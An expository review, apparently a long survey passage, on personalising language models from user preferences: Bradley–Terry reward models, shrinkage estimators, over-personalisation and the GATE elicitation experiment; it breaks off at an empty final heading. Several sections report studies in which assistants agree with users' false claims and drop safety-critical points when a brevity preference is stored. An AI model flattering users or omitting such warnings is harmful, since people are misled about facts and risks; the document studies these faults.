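# Does personalising language models from elicited preferences overfit them to individual users?

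## What it means to fit a language model to one person

Personalising a language model means making its behaviour depend on which user it is serving. A system with only a few of one person's answers can overfit by learning accidental patterns in them, and then it predicts the person's next choices worse than it would have without those answers. Methods that keep their estimates for each user close to the population average mostly avoid this, but in tests on real people's preferences, their adjustments for individual users have often added little. Assistants with a stored profile have other problems that are easily confused with overfitting. They use a genuine preference where it does not belong, or they agree with the user when they should not.

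The models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini get much of their manner from a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give preferred responses higher scores. The developer then tunes the language model towards responses that score well. The standard method combines all the comparisons, regardless of who made them, and so produces a pooled model. This is sensible where people agree, but often they don't. For example, one reader might want two sentences while another wants the full derivation.

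One imaginary user will serve for most of what follows, a person who says they like tennis articles and short answers.

### Getting the preference out of a person

Elicitation means getting information about someone's preferences. The easiest way is to let the person write a description, but descriptions can be ambiguous. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who enjoys tennis articles, who may follow the professional circuit or may want a better serve. Labelled examples, where the person marks articles they would or would not read, are more concrete, but a few marked tennis articles still leave open whether tennis satire counts. In active learning, the system chooses each new example by how informative its label would be. Li and colleagues had a language model write the questions itself, as invented cases to judge,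 yes-or-no questions or open questions. All of these methods take the user's time, so they aimed to minimise a weighted sum of the user's effort and the mismatch between the model's choices and the user's.

In pairwise comparison, a person sees two responses and picks one, without having to describe themselves. For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 participants from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and rated responses from up to four models on a sliding scale. Such ratings convert easily into pairs. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) later used the dataset for a trial with people in *PRISM-X*. Comparisons are useful because people often cannot say why they prefer one answer to another, but the choice itself doesn't show the reason either.

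To turn choices into scores, most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′,

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward model's score. Suppose a short answer scores 1.5 for the tennis reader and a long one scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that the reader picks the short answer is about 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result.

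### Getting it into the model

The simplest way to personalise a model is to add text about the user to its context, without changing its parameters. For example, a line such as "prefers short, simple answers" can go in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Deployed assistants mostly use this method. Kirk and colleagues tried two versions of such text. The short one contained demographic facts and was about 175 tokens (word fragments) long. The longer one, at about 580 tokens, added a summary of the person's stated preferences, past conversations and ratings.

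A developer can instead train a reward model for the user. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares several designs. The simplest trains a separate reward model for each person, using only that person's comparisons. This would be ideal with enough data, but few users will ever supply enough.

Hence the compromise of a learned user vector. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward for person h as

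r_h(x,y) = ⟨φ(x,y), w_h⟩.

The function φ, which all users share, turns a response into a list of numbers called features. One might track length and another friendliness, but the features are learned in training and need not match anything we have a name for. The vector w_h holds one weight per feature, representing how much this person likes or dislikes it, and the reward is the weighted sum of the features. When a new user arrives, the system freezes φ and fits only w_h by ordinary logistic regression, which used between 10 and 50 choices in their experiments. The reward model can steer a language model, for instance by picking the best-scoring of several draft answers. Kirk and colleagues instead trained user vectors directly into the language model, without a separate reward model, as ten artificial tokens placed before the prompt. In their system, a new user gets a generic vector learned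 from all users.

### Before the person has said anything

That generic vector is a prior, meaning what a system assumes about a person's preferences before the person has given any evidence. The posterior is what the system believes after taking the person's answers into account. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) describes how the two are related for consumer choices, such as whether to take a train or a car. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each candidate set of preferences by how likely those preferences make the observed choices. Before any choices have been observed, a situation called the cold start, the posterior equals the prior, so the prior alone determines what the system does. A new user's prior can be a population prior, based on what earlier users chose, or an uninformed prior, which is centred on zero and favours no option over another.

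A language model cannot be uninformed in that sense. Every answer has some length and tone, and training on other people's text and ratings has already biased the model's choice of both. A new user who asks about the Wimbledon draw may get three paragraphs because raters generally liked three paragraphs. This bias acts as a prior even if nobody wrote it down as a probability distribution.

The fit needs some prior in any case. Suppose the tennis reader picks the shorter answer in all five comparisons. If the reward difference is d each time, the Bradley–Terry model gives that run a probability of σ(d)⁵, which is 0.21 at d = 1, 0.78 at d = 3 and 0.99 at d = 6. Because this probability keeps rising with d, a fit based only on the five choices will increase d without limit, approaching certainty that this person will never again choose a longer answer. A prior prevents this, commonly through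 shrinkage, which pulls the estimate for one person towards the population average, most strongly when the person has made few choices.

### Three faults and how to detect them

**Overfitting.** Suppose that in those five comparisons the shorter answer also happened to be the one with bullet points. A system that fits all five perfectly may end up favouring bullet points, which the reader does not care about. Researchers can detect this by comparing the adapted model's accuracy with that of an unadapted model on held-out choices, meaning choices by the same person that were not used for fitting.

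*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports results on comparisons from 200 real annotators. An earlier personalisation method called LoRe reproduced 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only about 61% of the held-out ones, compared with 64% for the unadapted reward model. The drop from 99.5% to 61% shows that LoRe memorised its training choices, and the shortfall against 64% shows that this personalisation did harm. The paper's own method, which is more tightly constrained, reproduced 72.5% of the training choices and 67% of the held-out ones. Even so, when it had just five comparisons from a new user, adapting to that user lowered accuracy by about one percentage point compared with treating them as average.

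*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) defines over-personalisation as applying a preference that the context rules out. Suppose a system has correctly learned that a reader likes tennis and short answers. It might then open a letter to the reader's insurer with a joke about double faults, or explain how to contest a bill in two sentences that leave out the deadline. More data from the reader would not fix these mistakes, because the system's estimates of the preferences are already correct.

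To detect it, a tester must decide in advance which preferences belong in which task, then count both the preferences wrongly applied and those wrongly left out. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) did this for formal messages to recipients such as tax agents and loan officers. GPT-5.2, since superseded, applied 87% of the preferences that belonged and 41% of those that did not. Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% and 86%, which is close to applying every preference in every message. Every model tested could recite the stored preferences without error, so forgetting does not explain these results. The annotators kept only clear cases, and who should set the limits in unclear ones is disputed.

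Short answers also need to be checked for what they leave out. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) asked five models the same everyday questions with and without the saved line "Prefers short, simple answers", and counted answers that dropped a point critical to the user's decision or safety. With the line, the share of such answers rose in every model, from 16% to 64% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% in GPT-6 Luna, the least affected. A short answer can still include the critical point. When asked where to put a generator, the same Gemini model kept the warning about distance in a 23-word answer.

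A slower form of the fault is narrowing, where the tennis reader asks for weekend ideas and gets only tennis. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure it by the share of options useful to that person that the model still suggests once it has their profile.

An assistant is being sycophantic if it agrees with a user who says that only tennis players get tennis elbow, because the claim is false. Counting how often an assistant agrees would not be enough to detect sycophancy, since it should agree with true claims, such as that Wimbledon is played on grass. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies inappropriate agreement, which requires the tester to first establish whether the user's claim is true. The researchers sent each message with and without a matching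 user profile in front of it. Across 14 models, adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

### Why users' ratings can rise all the same

Satisfaction scores are separate from these measurements and can rise while all three faults are present. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants to talk with four models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, people rated the model tuned to them individually 5.8 points above the untuned one. A model tuned on everyone's pooled preferences gained 4.3 points. About three quarters of the improvement was therefore available without knowing anything about the individual, and a gain like that could easily offset the harm from a user-specific part that had overfitted. The difference between the two tuned models, about 1.5 points, isolates the effect of personalisation.

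Sycophancy raises users' ratings. Tuning in the same trial increased sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants gave about 2.3 more rating points for each extra point of sycophancy, with answer length and other traits held constant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports 9% higher quality ratings for sycophantic responses. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant set up to be objective scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. People may be rewarding something other than the advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority chose the sycophantic style because it made them feel understood, while three weeks of it left users less satisfied with their real-world social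 interactions. If the tennis reader prefers answers that agree with them, even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will favour agreement.

Over-personalisation escapes notice because users cannot mark an answer down for omitting a warning they never knew existed. In Cahyono's tests, between 78% and 96% of the answers that dropped a critical point with the saved line in place gave no sign of the omission.

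### The opposite fault

A developer could avoid all this by not personalising, but the model would then underfit. Barreto and colleagues give the standard illustration, in which 51% of people prefer the first of two answers to a subjective question and 49% prefer the second. A system that cannot tell users apart may always give the first answer, which leaves 49% of them dissatisfied every time, or it may draw the answers in proportion to their popularity, which leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. A pooled Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would put the two answers just 0.04 apart in reward, which describes a nearly indifferent person who may not exist in the population. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, adds that the losses add up for an atypical user, who may be in the minority on formality,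 detail and style all at once.

The possible gain from personalisation depends on how individual preferences produce the 51/49 split. Let z be the probability that a given person prefers the first answer. Without knowing the person, the best achievable success rate is the larger of E[z] and 1 − E[z], here 0.51. Knowing the person raises it to the average of max(z, 1 − z). If everyone has a firm view, so that each z is 0 or 1, that average is 1 and personalisation adds 49 percentage points. If everyone has z = 0.51, the average is still 0.51 and personalisation adds nothing. The pooled percentages are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires repeated choices by the same people.

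Dong and colleagues call the recoverable gap the room for personalisation, and it varies a great deal between datasets. In a dataset built from eight simulated users, the majority's choice matched individual users' choices between 33% and 93% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Among five human annotators comparing summaries of Reddit posts, the majority's choice matched each annotator's 81% to 87% of the time. People are not perfectly consistent with themselves, which Dong and colleagues estimate limits accuracy to roughly 90%, so much of the remaining mismatch for these annotators is noise that no model of the individual could predict.

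## What statistical theory says about learning from a few answers

Suppose a single number describes how strongly the tennis reader favours short answers, and each thing they tell the system reports that number with some random error. The system then has two guesses to work from. The average of the reader's own answers comes out right in the long run, but after two or three answers it may be far off. The population mean is steady, but it is wrong by however much this reader differs from other people. Shrinkage mixes the two:

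estimate = w × (the user's own average) + (1 − w) × (the population mean).

At w = 1 the system takes the answers at face value, and at w = 0 it treats the reader as average. In this simple setting, overfitting means setting w too high.

Let t be the variance of the true preference between users, s the variance of the noise in one answer, and n the number of answers. The user's own average has an expected squared error of s/n, and the population mean has one of t. These errors are independent, so the mixture has a mean squared error of

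w² × s/n + (1 − w)² × t.

This is smallest where w × s/n = (1 − w) × t, which gives

w = t / (t + s/n).

Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, derive the same weight from Bayes' rule, assuming that preferences and noise are both normally distributed. The estimate is then the posterior mean.

Take t = 1 and s = 4, so that a single answer is a good deal noisier than people are different.

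| Answers (n) | Weight (w) | Error from own answers alone | Error from population mean alone | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |

After one answer, a system that relies only on the reader's answers has four times the error of one that ignores them. A correctly weighted mixture of the two has less error than either after any number of answers, although by 16 answers it is only slightly better than the reader's own average.

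The weight also equals n/(n + s/t), which means the prior counts as much as s/t extra answers, all exactly average. Here s/t is 4, so the reader's own answers outweigh the prior from the fifth answer on.

### Borrowing from other users

A system has to estimate the population mean and t from other people's data. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, illustrate this with the 1992 coronary bypass surgery results of ten New York hospitals. On a scale where the state average is 0 and each hospital's score has a noise variance of 1, the squared scores add up to 11.62. If the hospitals were equally good, noise alone would give a total of about 10, so most of the spread in scores is probably noise. The James–Stein estimator, a classic shrinkage formula, sets the weight on each hospital's own score at 1 − 8/11.62, or about 0.31. This lowers the best hospital's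 score from 2.05 to 0.64 and the estimated total squared error from 10 to about 4.5.

Charles Stein had shown in 1955 that with three or more such averages, some form of shrinkage lowers the expected total error whatever the true values are. The result surprised statisticians because it doesn't assume that the hospitals resemble one another. It does assume that the averages are equally noisy, which isn't the case when users have given different numbers of answers. Morris and Lysy explain that keeping Stein's guarantee in that case means shrinking the noisiest averages least, when they should be shrunk most. The usual multilevel model treats users as draws from a population and shrinks the average of a user with three answers more than that of a user with thirty, but it no longer guarantees a lower expected total error for every possible set of true values.

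A service can also learn the prior while it runs. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, built a tutoring system that starts with no preference data and learns a prior from earlier users' finished sessions. Each simulated student asked 24 questions and, for each one, chose between two answers in different teaching styles, drawn from a set of six. The system removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing random pairs of styles, a little over half of what a model fitted to each student in hindsight could remove. An "evidence gate" uses the learned prior only while it predicts better than learning each user from scratch, which matters if new users have little in common with earlier ones. Language models played the students, so the gains may not be the same size with real people.

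### Who pays for the lower average

The errors in the table are averages over users. For a user whose true preference lies a distance d from the mean, the expected squared error under shrinkage is w² × s/n + (1 − w)² × d². With four answers, this is 0.25 + 0.25d², compared with 1 when using the user's answers alone. Shrinkage is therefore worse for users more than about 1.73 standard deviations from the mean (d² above 3), who make up roughly 8% of users under a normal distribution.

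In general, shrinkage increases the error for users whose distance d from the mean satisfies d² > 2t + s/n, a threshold that falls as answers accumulate. About 1.4% of users lose from shrinkage after one answer and about 13% after sixteen, though by then each of them loses less. For someone three standard deviations from the mean, the error after one answer is 5.9 with shrinkage and 4 without it. After four answers it is 2.5 against 1, and after sixteen it is 0.52 against 0.25. This person's error with shrinkage is largest relative to their error without it in the middle of that range.

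*Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern in records of yogurt purchases. It compared hierarchical Bayes, the standard shrinkage method in marketing, with a model pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. The pretrained model predicted held-out purchases better, and its lead was largest for consumers with 10 to 40 recorded purchases. Liu and Zhang attribute this to shrinkage distorting the estimates for atypical consumers. That explanation fits the arithmetic, but the two methods differ in other ways, and the pretrained model also relies on a prior, which it learned from the synthetic tables.

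Morris and Lysy point out that, for a single average taken alone, no rule has a lower expected error than the average itself at every possible true value. Any method that lowers the total error across people must therefore do worse for some individuals in some cases. The total also counts everyone's errors equally, but long answers, for example, are a nuisance to most people and unusable for someone with poor eyesight. If some errors are given more weight, the James–Stein formula may no longer do better than separate averages.

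Shrinkage can reduce squared error and still make the system choose the wrong response more often. Suppose the average person prefers long answers, and the point of indifference is one standard deviation from the mean, towards short answers. The tennis reader is at 1.5, and so mildly prefers short answers. Shrinkage reduces squared error for this reader, since 1.5 is below 1.73. But with four answers and a weight of 0.5, the system will choose the short response only if the average of the reader's answers is above 2, which happens 31% of the time. If it used the reader's answers alone, it would choose correctly 69% of the time. Shrinkage can therefore cause more wrong choices for people who disagree mildly with the majority than for people who disagree strongly, because halving the estimate of a strong preference is less likely to move it across the point of indifference.

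Users near the average face the opposite problem, because their answers tend to pull the system away from a guess that was already good. With four answers, the roughly 44% of users within about 0.58 standard deviations of the mean get a worse estimate, in expectation, than if the system had assumed they were average. The system cannot identify these users in advance, so personalising means accepting small losses for them in exchange for larger gains for others.

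### Limiting the damage

The Bayes estimate does badly when the true value lies far from the prior mean, as it does for atypical users. About fifty years ago, the statisticians Efron and Morris addressed this problem by proposing compromises between the Bayes estimate and the estimate from the data alone. They later limited how far shrinkage may move any one estimate, a method known as limited translation. It protects individuals while giving up only a small part of the reduction in total error.

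Suppose, in the running example, that the system may never move its estimate more than 1 unit from the user's own average. With four answers, ordinary shrinkage gives an error of 4.25 for a user four standard deviations from the mean. The limit reduces that error to about 2, compared with 1 from using the user's own average alone. The limit changes little for users near the mean, because ordinary shrinkage rarely moves their estimates by more than 1 unit.

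Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, extend the idea to models with many parameters. They fit every person's model at once and add a penalty proportional to the distance between each person's parameters and a shared centre. This penalty pulls equally hard at any distance, which limits how far it can move an outlier's estimate, whereas the usual squared penalty pulls hardest on the people furthest away. It can also set small differences to exactly zero, so that people with similar parameters share one estimate. The centre is an average that resists outliers. Up to a logarithmic factor, the method's error is as low as that of the better of two simple policies, fitting everyone separately or pooling everyone, even when it is not known in advance which is better.

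Duan and Wang recommend a penalty proportional to √(d/n), where d is now the number of parameters per person. A user vector with 32 weights therefore needs a stronger penalty than a single number does, because the same few answers have to determine all 32.

### When the prior is wrong

So far the system has used the true value of t. Suppose instead that it uses t = 0.1 when the true value is 1, which greatly understates how much people differ. The prior now counts as 40 answers instead of four. After 36 real answers, the weight on the reader's own average is 36/76, or about 0.47, when it should be 0.9. The mean squared error is 0.30, nearly three times the 0.11 from using the reader's own answers alone. From the sixth answer on, ignoring the prior would give users better results on average. The system underfits, because it keeps treating the reader as average despite the evidence. This mistake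 is realistic, since tests have found language models overconfident in their guesses about people's preferences.

Now suppose the system assumes t = 10. The prior then counts as less than half an answer, and the first answer gets a weight of 0.71. The mean squared error after that answer is 2.1, compared with 1 if the system had treated the reader as average. Its estimates stay worse than the population mean through the third answer. The system overfits here only because it overestimates how much people vary.

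More data will eventually correct either mistake, provided that the data are informative. According to Fairall and Glinnan, any fixed prior stops mattering when the information about a quantity keeps growing with the sample, but it continues to shape the estimate at any sample size if that information stays bounded. The tennis reader's five comparisons provide only bounded information, because the shorter answer was always the one with bullet points. Five hundred more comparisons with the same flaw would show clearly that the reader likes short bulleted answers, but the estimate of how much the reader values shortness and how much bullets would still depend on the prior. To separate the two, the system needs to ask a different question, such as whether the reader prefers a short answer in plain prose or a long one with bullets.

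Fairall and Glinnan advise researchers to report how their estimates change over a range of pooling strengths, instead of picking one and hiding the choice. They suggest cross-validation, which tests each strength on data left out of the fit, as a rough guide to a good one.

### Shrinkage in a reward model

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this formula to reward models. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, where "empirical Bayes" means that the prior comes from the other raters' data. People use a 0–100 rating scale differently. Some give everything high marks, while others bunch their marks in the middle. Raj therefore left the pooled reward model as it was and fitted a straight line for each rater:

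rating = slope × reward score + offset + noise.

The procedure fits each rater's line by ordinary least squares, then estimates t, the variance of the true slopes across raters. The fitted slopes vary more than the true ones because each contains noise, so Raj estimated t by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the fitted slopes. If the result is negative, the procedure sets t to zero and gives everyone the population slope. Otherwise it shrinks each fitted slope towards the population slope, giving the rater's own slope the weight t/(t + V), where V is the noise variance of that slope. It treats the offsets the same way.

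Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM participants who had each given at least six ratings. The root-mean-square error on held-out ratings was 27.13 points with the raw reward scores, 25.52 with one line for everybody, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.33 with the shrunken lines. The shrunken lines cut the error by 8.6% relative to the common line, but the separate lines had already cut it by 7% without shrinkage.

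The advantage of shrinkage is clearer when ratings are scarce. Raj found that a rater's own line needed 20 ratings to match the common line, while the shrunken line beat it from five. For the offset, Raj estimated the noise variance of one rating at about 552 and the variance between raters at about 116, so the prior has the weight of roughly 4.8 ratings, close to the four in the worked example. At around three ratings, however, shrinkage did worse than the common line. Raj attributes this to the trade-off between bias and variance. But with the right variances, the formula does at least as well on average as the population mean, so some assumption behind it must fail when a rater has given only three ratings. Raj advises using the common line until a user has given five.

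Compared with the common line, the method helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. Raj links the losses to the rare, truly extreme rater, but the arithmetic for squared error suggests that moving part of the way from the population mean towards a person's own answers should mostly hurt people who were already close to the mean. Shrinkage would hurt extreme raters by keeping their estimates too close to the mean, and that loss would appear in a comparison with their own lines. The shrunken line beat the rater's own line for 77.3% of raters, so up to 22.7% might have done better without shrinkage. This is more than the worked example would predict, although chance in the held-out ratings also accounts for some of the losses.

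These adjustments did not improve the reward model's accuracy at predicting which of two responses a rater preferred, which stayed at 68.34%. Raj proves that it must stay the same, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two scores. Shrinking the offsets alone reduced error by 7.5%, and the offsets gave a gain even when Raj scrambled the reward scores to remove their information. Most of the improvement therefore comes from learning how generously each person marks. The slopes add about one percentage point to the reduction in error and make the model's stated confidence in its choices more accurate. Raj's results are good evidence that shrinkage prevents overfitting of rating scales, but they provide little evidence about whether a personalised model gives people answers they like better.

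The method cut the error by 9.7% on a second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful responses were on a 0–100 scale. But it barely helped on a dataset with five-point preference ratings, because such ratings do not fit the normal distributions that the method assumes. Raj's formula predicted a gain of 18% on that dataset, and the actual gain was 0.5%.

### Why more answers cannot replace more raters

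Shrinkage depends on what a system has learned from other people, and therefore on how many people its training data covers. Barreto and colleagues distinguish between intra-user generalisation, in which a reward model predicts new choices by the people who supplied its training data, and inter-user generalisation, in which it predicts the choices of anyone in the population, including people who supplied no data. A deployed assistant needs inter-user generalisation, and a model can do well at intra-user generalisation without it.

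Their Proposition 1 limits how far a model's loss on its training data can differ from its true loss over the whole population. Suppose m randomly drawn raters each judge n comparisons. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|true loss − training loss| ≤ (1/3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18gm(W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. W is the within-user variance, which is how much the loss varies between comparisons for the same person, averaged over people. B is the between-user variance, which is how much the average loss varies from person to person. The number g grows slowly as the required certainty increases, and is about 3.7 for δ = 0.05.

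The proof first averages each rater's n losses into one number. This gives m independent numbers, whereas the separate losses from the same rater are related. Each average has a variance of W/n + B, since averaging over a person's comparisons reduces the noise within that person but not the differences between people. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result on how far the average of bounded random numbers can stray from its expected value, then gives the limit. The same split appeared in the shrinkage formula, where a user's own average varies by s/n around that user's true value and the true values vary by t.

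Take δ = 0.05, W = 0.05 and B = 0.02.

| Raters (m) | Answers from each (n) | Total answers | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.057 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.024 |

With 1,000 answers in total, using 1,000 raters instead of 100 cuts the bound by more than half. Once the 100 raters have answered ten times each, further answers from them barely reduce the bound, because they shrink W/n but not B/m. With these variances, 234 people who answer once each give a smaller bound than 100 people do, however many times the 100 answer.

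Barreto and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed budget, the bound is lowest with one answer per rater. This does not show how best to train a personalised model, because the bound concerns only the gap between training loss and true loss, which can be small even when both are high. With one answer from each person, a firm preference looks the same in the data as a random choice, so a model cannot learn how individuals differ. A developer needs many raters and some repeated answers from each, but Proposition 1 covers only the need for many raters.

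Raters must also differ in how they weigh the features of a response. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies models that, like Barreto and colleagues', give each user a set of weights on shared features. If every rater who likes short answers also likes friendly ones, in the same proportion, a learner can estimate only the combined value of the two features from their choices, not the value of each. Kang proves that the users' weights must together cover every direction in the features that could change which response is best. If they do, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate eventually stops choosing inferior responses, so its total loss stays bounded. Otherwise, total loss grows at least logarithmically for every learner in a broad class. The theorem assumes a finite set of users and a clear gap between each user's best and second-best responses,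 which real users with nearly equal options will not always have.

### When a user-aware model is a handicap

*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) proves that, for a choice between two options, personalising cannot hurt on average if the system already knows every user's preferences, but a real system has to estimate them.

Suppose the 51/49 split from the previous section arises because every user picks the first answer with probability 0.51. A personalised system that asks each user once and then repeats their choice succeeds with probability 0.51² + 0.49², or 50.02%. This is worse than the pooled system's 51%, because the personalised system mistakes random variation in a user's choices for a preference. If each user instead always prefers the same answer, the same policy is right every time.

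Barreto and colleagues make this point in general form in their Proposition 2, which covers training that picks the best model from a large class. A class with more distinct models is more likely to contain one that fits the training data by luck. The proposition therefore replaces g with ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class, and doubles the bound. A user-aware class contains every pooled model and many others, so its N is larger.

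The penalty grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of N. With 1,000 raters, one answer each and the variances used above, raising N from a thousand to a million increases the penalty from about 0.084 to about 0.111, leaving out a small term for the approximation. The user-aware class has to make up that difference of 0.027 by fitting people more closely. It may do so easily when users disagree, but if they all share the same preferences, the best user-aware model is the pooled one, and the larger class needs more data to find it.

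### How far the theory reaches

These bounds are upper limits on error, so a design with a lower bound does not necessarily have lower error in a particular case, and a bound can be too high to be useful. The logarithm of the most general limit that Barreto and colleagues give for N grows with the number of users times the number of possible prompts times the square of the number of possible responses. For a language model, the resulting bound would be far above 1, the maximum possible loss. Further assumptions, such as a simple form for the user-specific part, can tighten it. The proposition also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the system will serve, which may not be true of paid annotators.

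A developer cannot easily check from the data how well shrinkage is working. Duan and Wang show that their method adapts to how similar people are, but that the data do not yield a useful estimate of its error, because the uncertainty in such an estimate is as large as the largest error the method could have made. Held-out choices can still show the average effect over many users, but they show very little about the effect on one person who has given five answers.

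The formulas also treat preferences as fixed. Puech and colleagues assume this only within a session, which is plausible, but an assistant with a memory may apply an answer given months earlier. If tastes drift, old answers should get less weight than new ones, but a plain average weights them equally. Raj tested one version of the problem by fitting on each person's earlier ratings and predicting the later ones. The gain over the common line fell only from 8.6% to 7.6%, so drift had little effect over the span of the PRISM study.

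Assuming that the noise is independent is riskier. Suppose the tennis reader gives all 16 answers on a busy morning, and 1 of the 4 units of noise variance comes from being in a hurry. Hurry shifts every answer by the same amount, so averaging does not remove its effect. The average of the reader's answers then has an error variance of 1 + 3/16, or about 1.19, instead of the 0.25 given by the formula. The system still gives this average a weight of 0.8, when the right weight is about 0.46, so its mean squared error is 0.80 instead of the calculated 0.20. It has overfitted to the effect of being in a hurry, and more answers that morning would lower the calculated error without making the estimate much more accurate. Raj's results provide weak evidence of this effect. When the held-out ratings came from a conversation not used in the fit, the gain from shrinkage fell to 5.9%, a larger drop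 than when predicting later ratings.

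## Experiments in which a model asks about preferences

Shrinkage works with whatever answers a person has given. A system that writes its own questions also influences which answers it gets, so it can collect less or more of the flawed evidence that no formula can repair. Much of the later work on this builds on the 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues, which appeared in final form at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

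### Five minutes of questions

Li and colleagues called their method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The weighted sum of effort and mismatch that they wanted to minimise, averaged over users, was

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s)).

Here s is the record of what the person told the system, C(s) is the effort it took, and A is the distance between the person's own judgements, f, and the model's judgements after reading the record, f̂(s). Li and colleagues did not optimise this sum directly. They gave everyone up to five minutes, which kept the effort roughly equal, and compared how well the model then predicted each person's judgements.

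GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, both asked the questions and made the predictions. Before writing each question, it read a description of the task and the conversation so far. One version of GATE asked about invented cases, another asked yes-or-no questions, and the third asked open questions. In early trials with unrestricted conversation, the model repeated itself or followed the user's latest remark and lost track of the task.

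The 388 participants each worked on one of three subjects. For 183, the subject was what they like to read, and they finished by marking which of 16 articles they would want to read. Another 121 discussed when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread and then judged 28 scenarios. The remaining 84 described what a valid email address looks like and then judged 54 examples. For comparison, some participants wrote a description of their preferences instead of answering questions, and some in the article group labelled existing articles. Each combination of method and subject had 19 to 31 people.

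GPT-4 read the record and predicted the probability that the person would say yes to each test case. If it gave 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. Li and colleagues repeated this for each minute of the conversation, subtracted GPT-4's score before any questions, and took the area under the resulting curve, so methods that learned quickly scored higher. The test cases were held-out choices, so a method that overfitted on average would score below zero.

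All three versions of GATE scored above zero on all three subjects. The gains were statistically significant for articles and moral scenarios, but for email addresses only the invented cases produced a significant gain. Open questions predicted what people wanted to read better than written descriptions or labelled articles did, and did about as well as written descriptions on the moral scenarios. Most of the improvement came from the early questions. So a few minutes of answers did not cause overfitting on average, although predictions could still have got worse for several of the 30 people in an average.

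Asking people about their preferences can only help if those preferences differ. Li and colleagues calculated the entropy of the participants' answers to each test case, which is 0 bits if everyone agrees and 1 bit if they split evenly. The average was 0.77 bits, which implies that always giving the majority's answer would be right between about 62% and 77% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the cases. This leaves plenty of room for personalisation, unless much of the disagreement is noise. However, Li and colleagues measured GATE's gain relative to GPT-4's own guess, which may be worse than the majority's answer, so part of the gain could come from correcting GPT-4's errors about people in general.

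People also overestimate how much they have told a system. Those who wrote descriptions rated how well they had covered their preferences, from 1 to 7. After they saw the test cases, the average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for bread. The tennis reader may not think of tennis satire until a satirical article appears. A system that assumes people don't care about anything they leave out will therefore make mistakes, even if everything they wrote is true.

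Answering questions might change people's preferences. To check this, Li and colleagues compared people who had answered GPT-4's questions with people who had only written descriptions, and found no systematic difference in the share of each group that said yes to each test case. This check would miss individual changes in opposite directions, which cancel out in a group. Participants could also look back at their earlier answers while judging the test cases. Li and colleagues told them to follow their intuition when it conflicted with those answers, but could not verify that they did. Anyone who tried to stay consistent with their earlier answers made GPT-4's predictions look better than they were.

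The test came minutes after the questions and covered the same subject, so the experiment could not show whether the answers would still be useful a week later or for another task. Longer studies have mostly addressed other issues. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek advice from models over five days. They found that several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use, with or without personalisation.

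Li and colleagues also did not test whether one person's transcript improves predictions of another person's choices. If the tennis reader's transcript improved predictions for a stranger almost as much as for the reader, most of the gain would come from information about articles and readers in general, and calling it personalisation would be misleading. This test would have required no extra interviews, since the transcripts and judgements already existed.

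### Answers that make predictions worse

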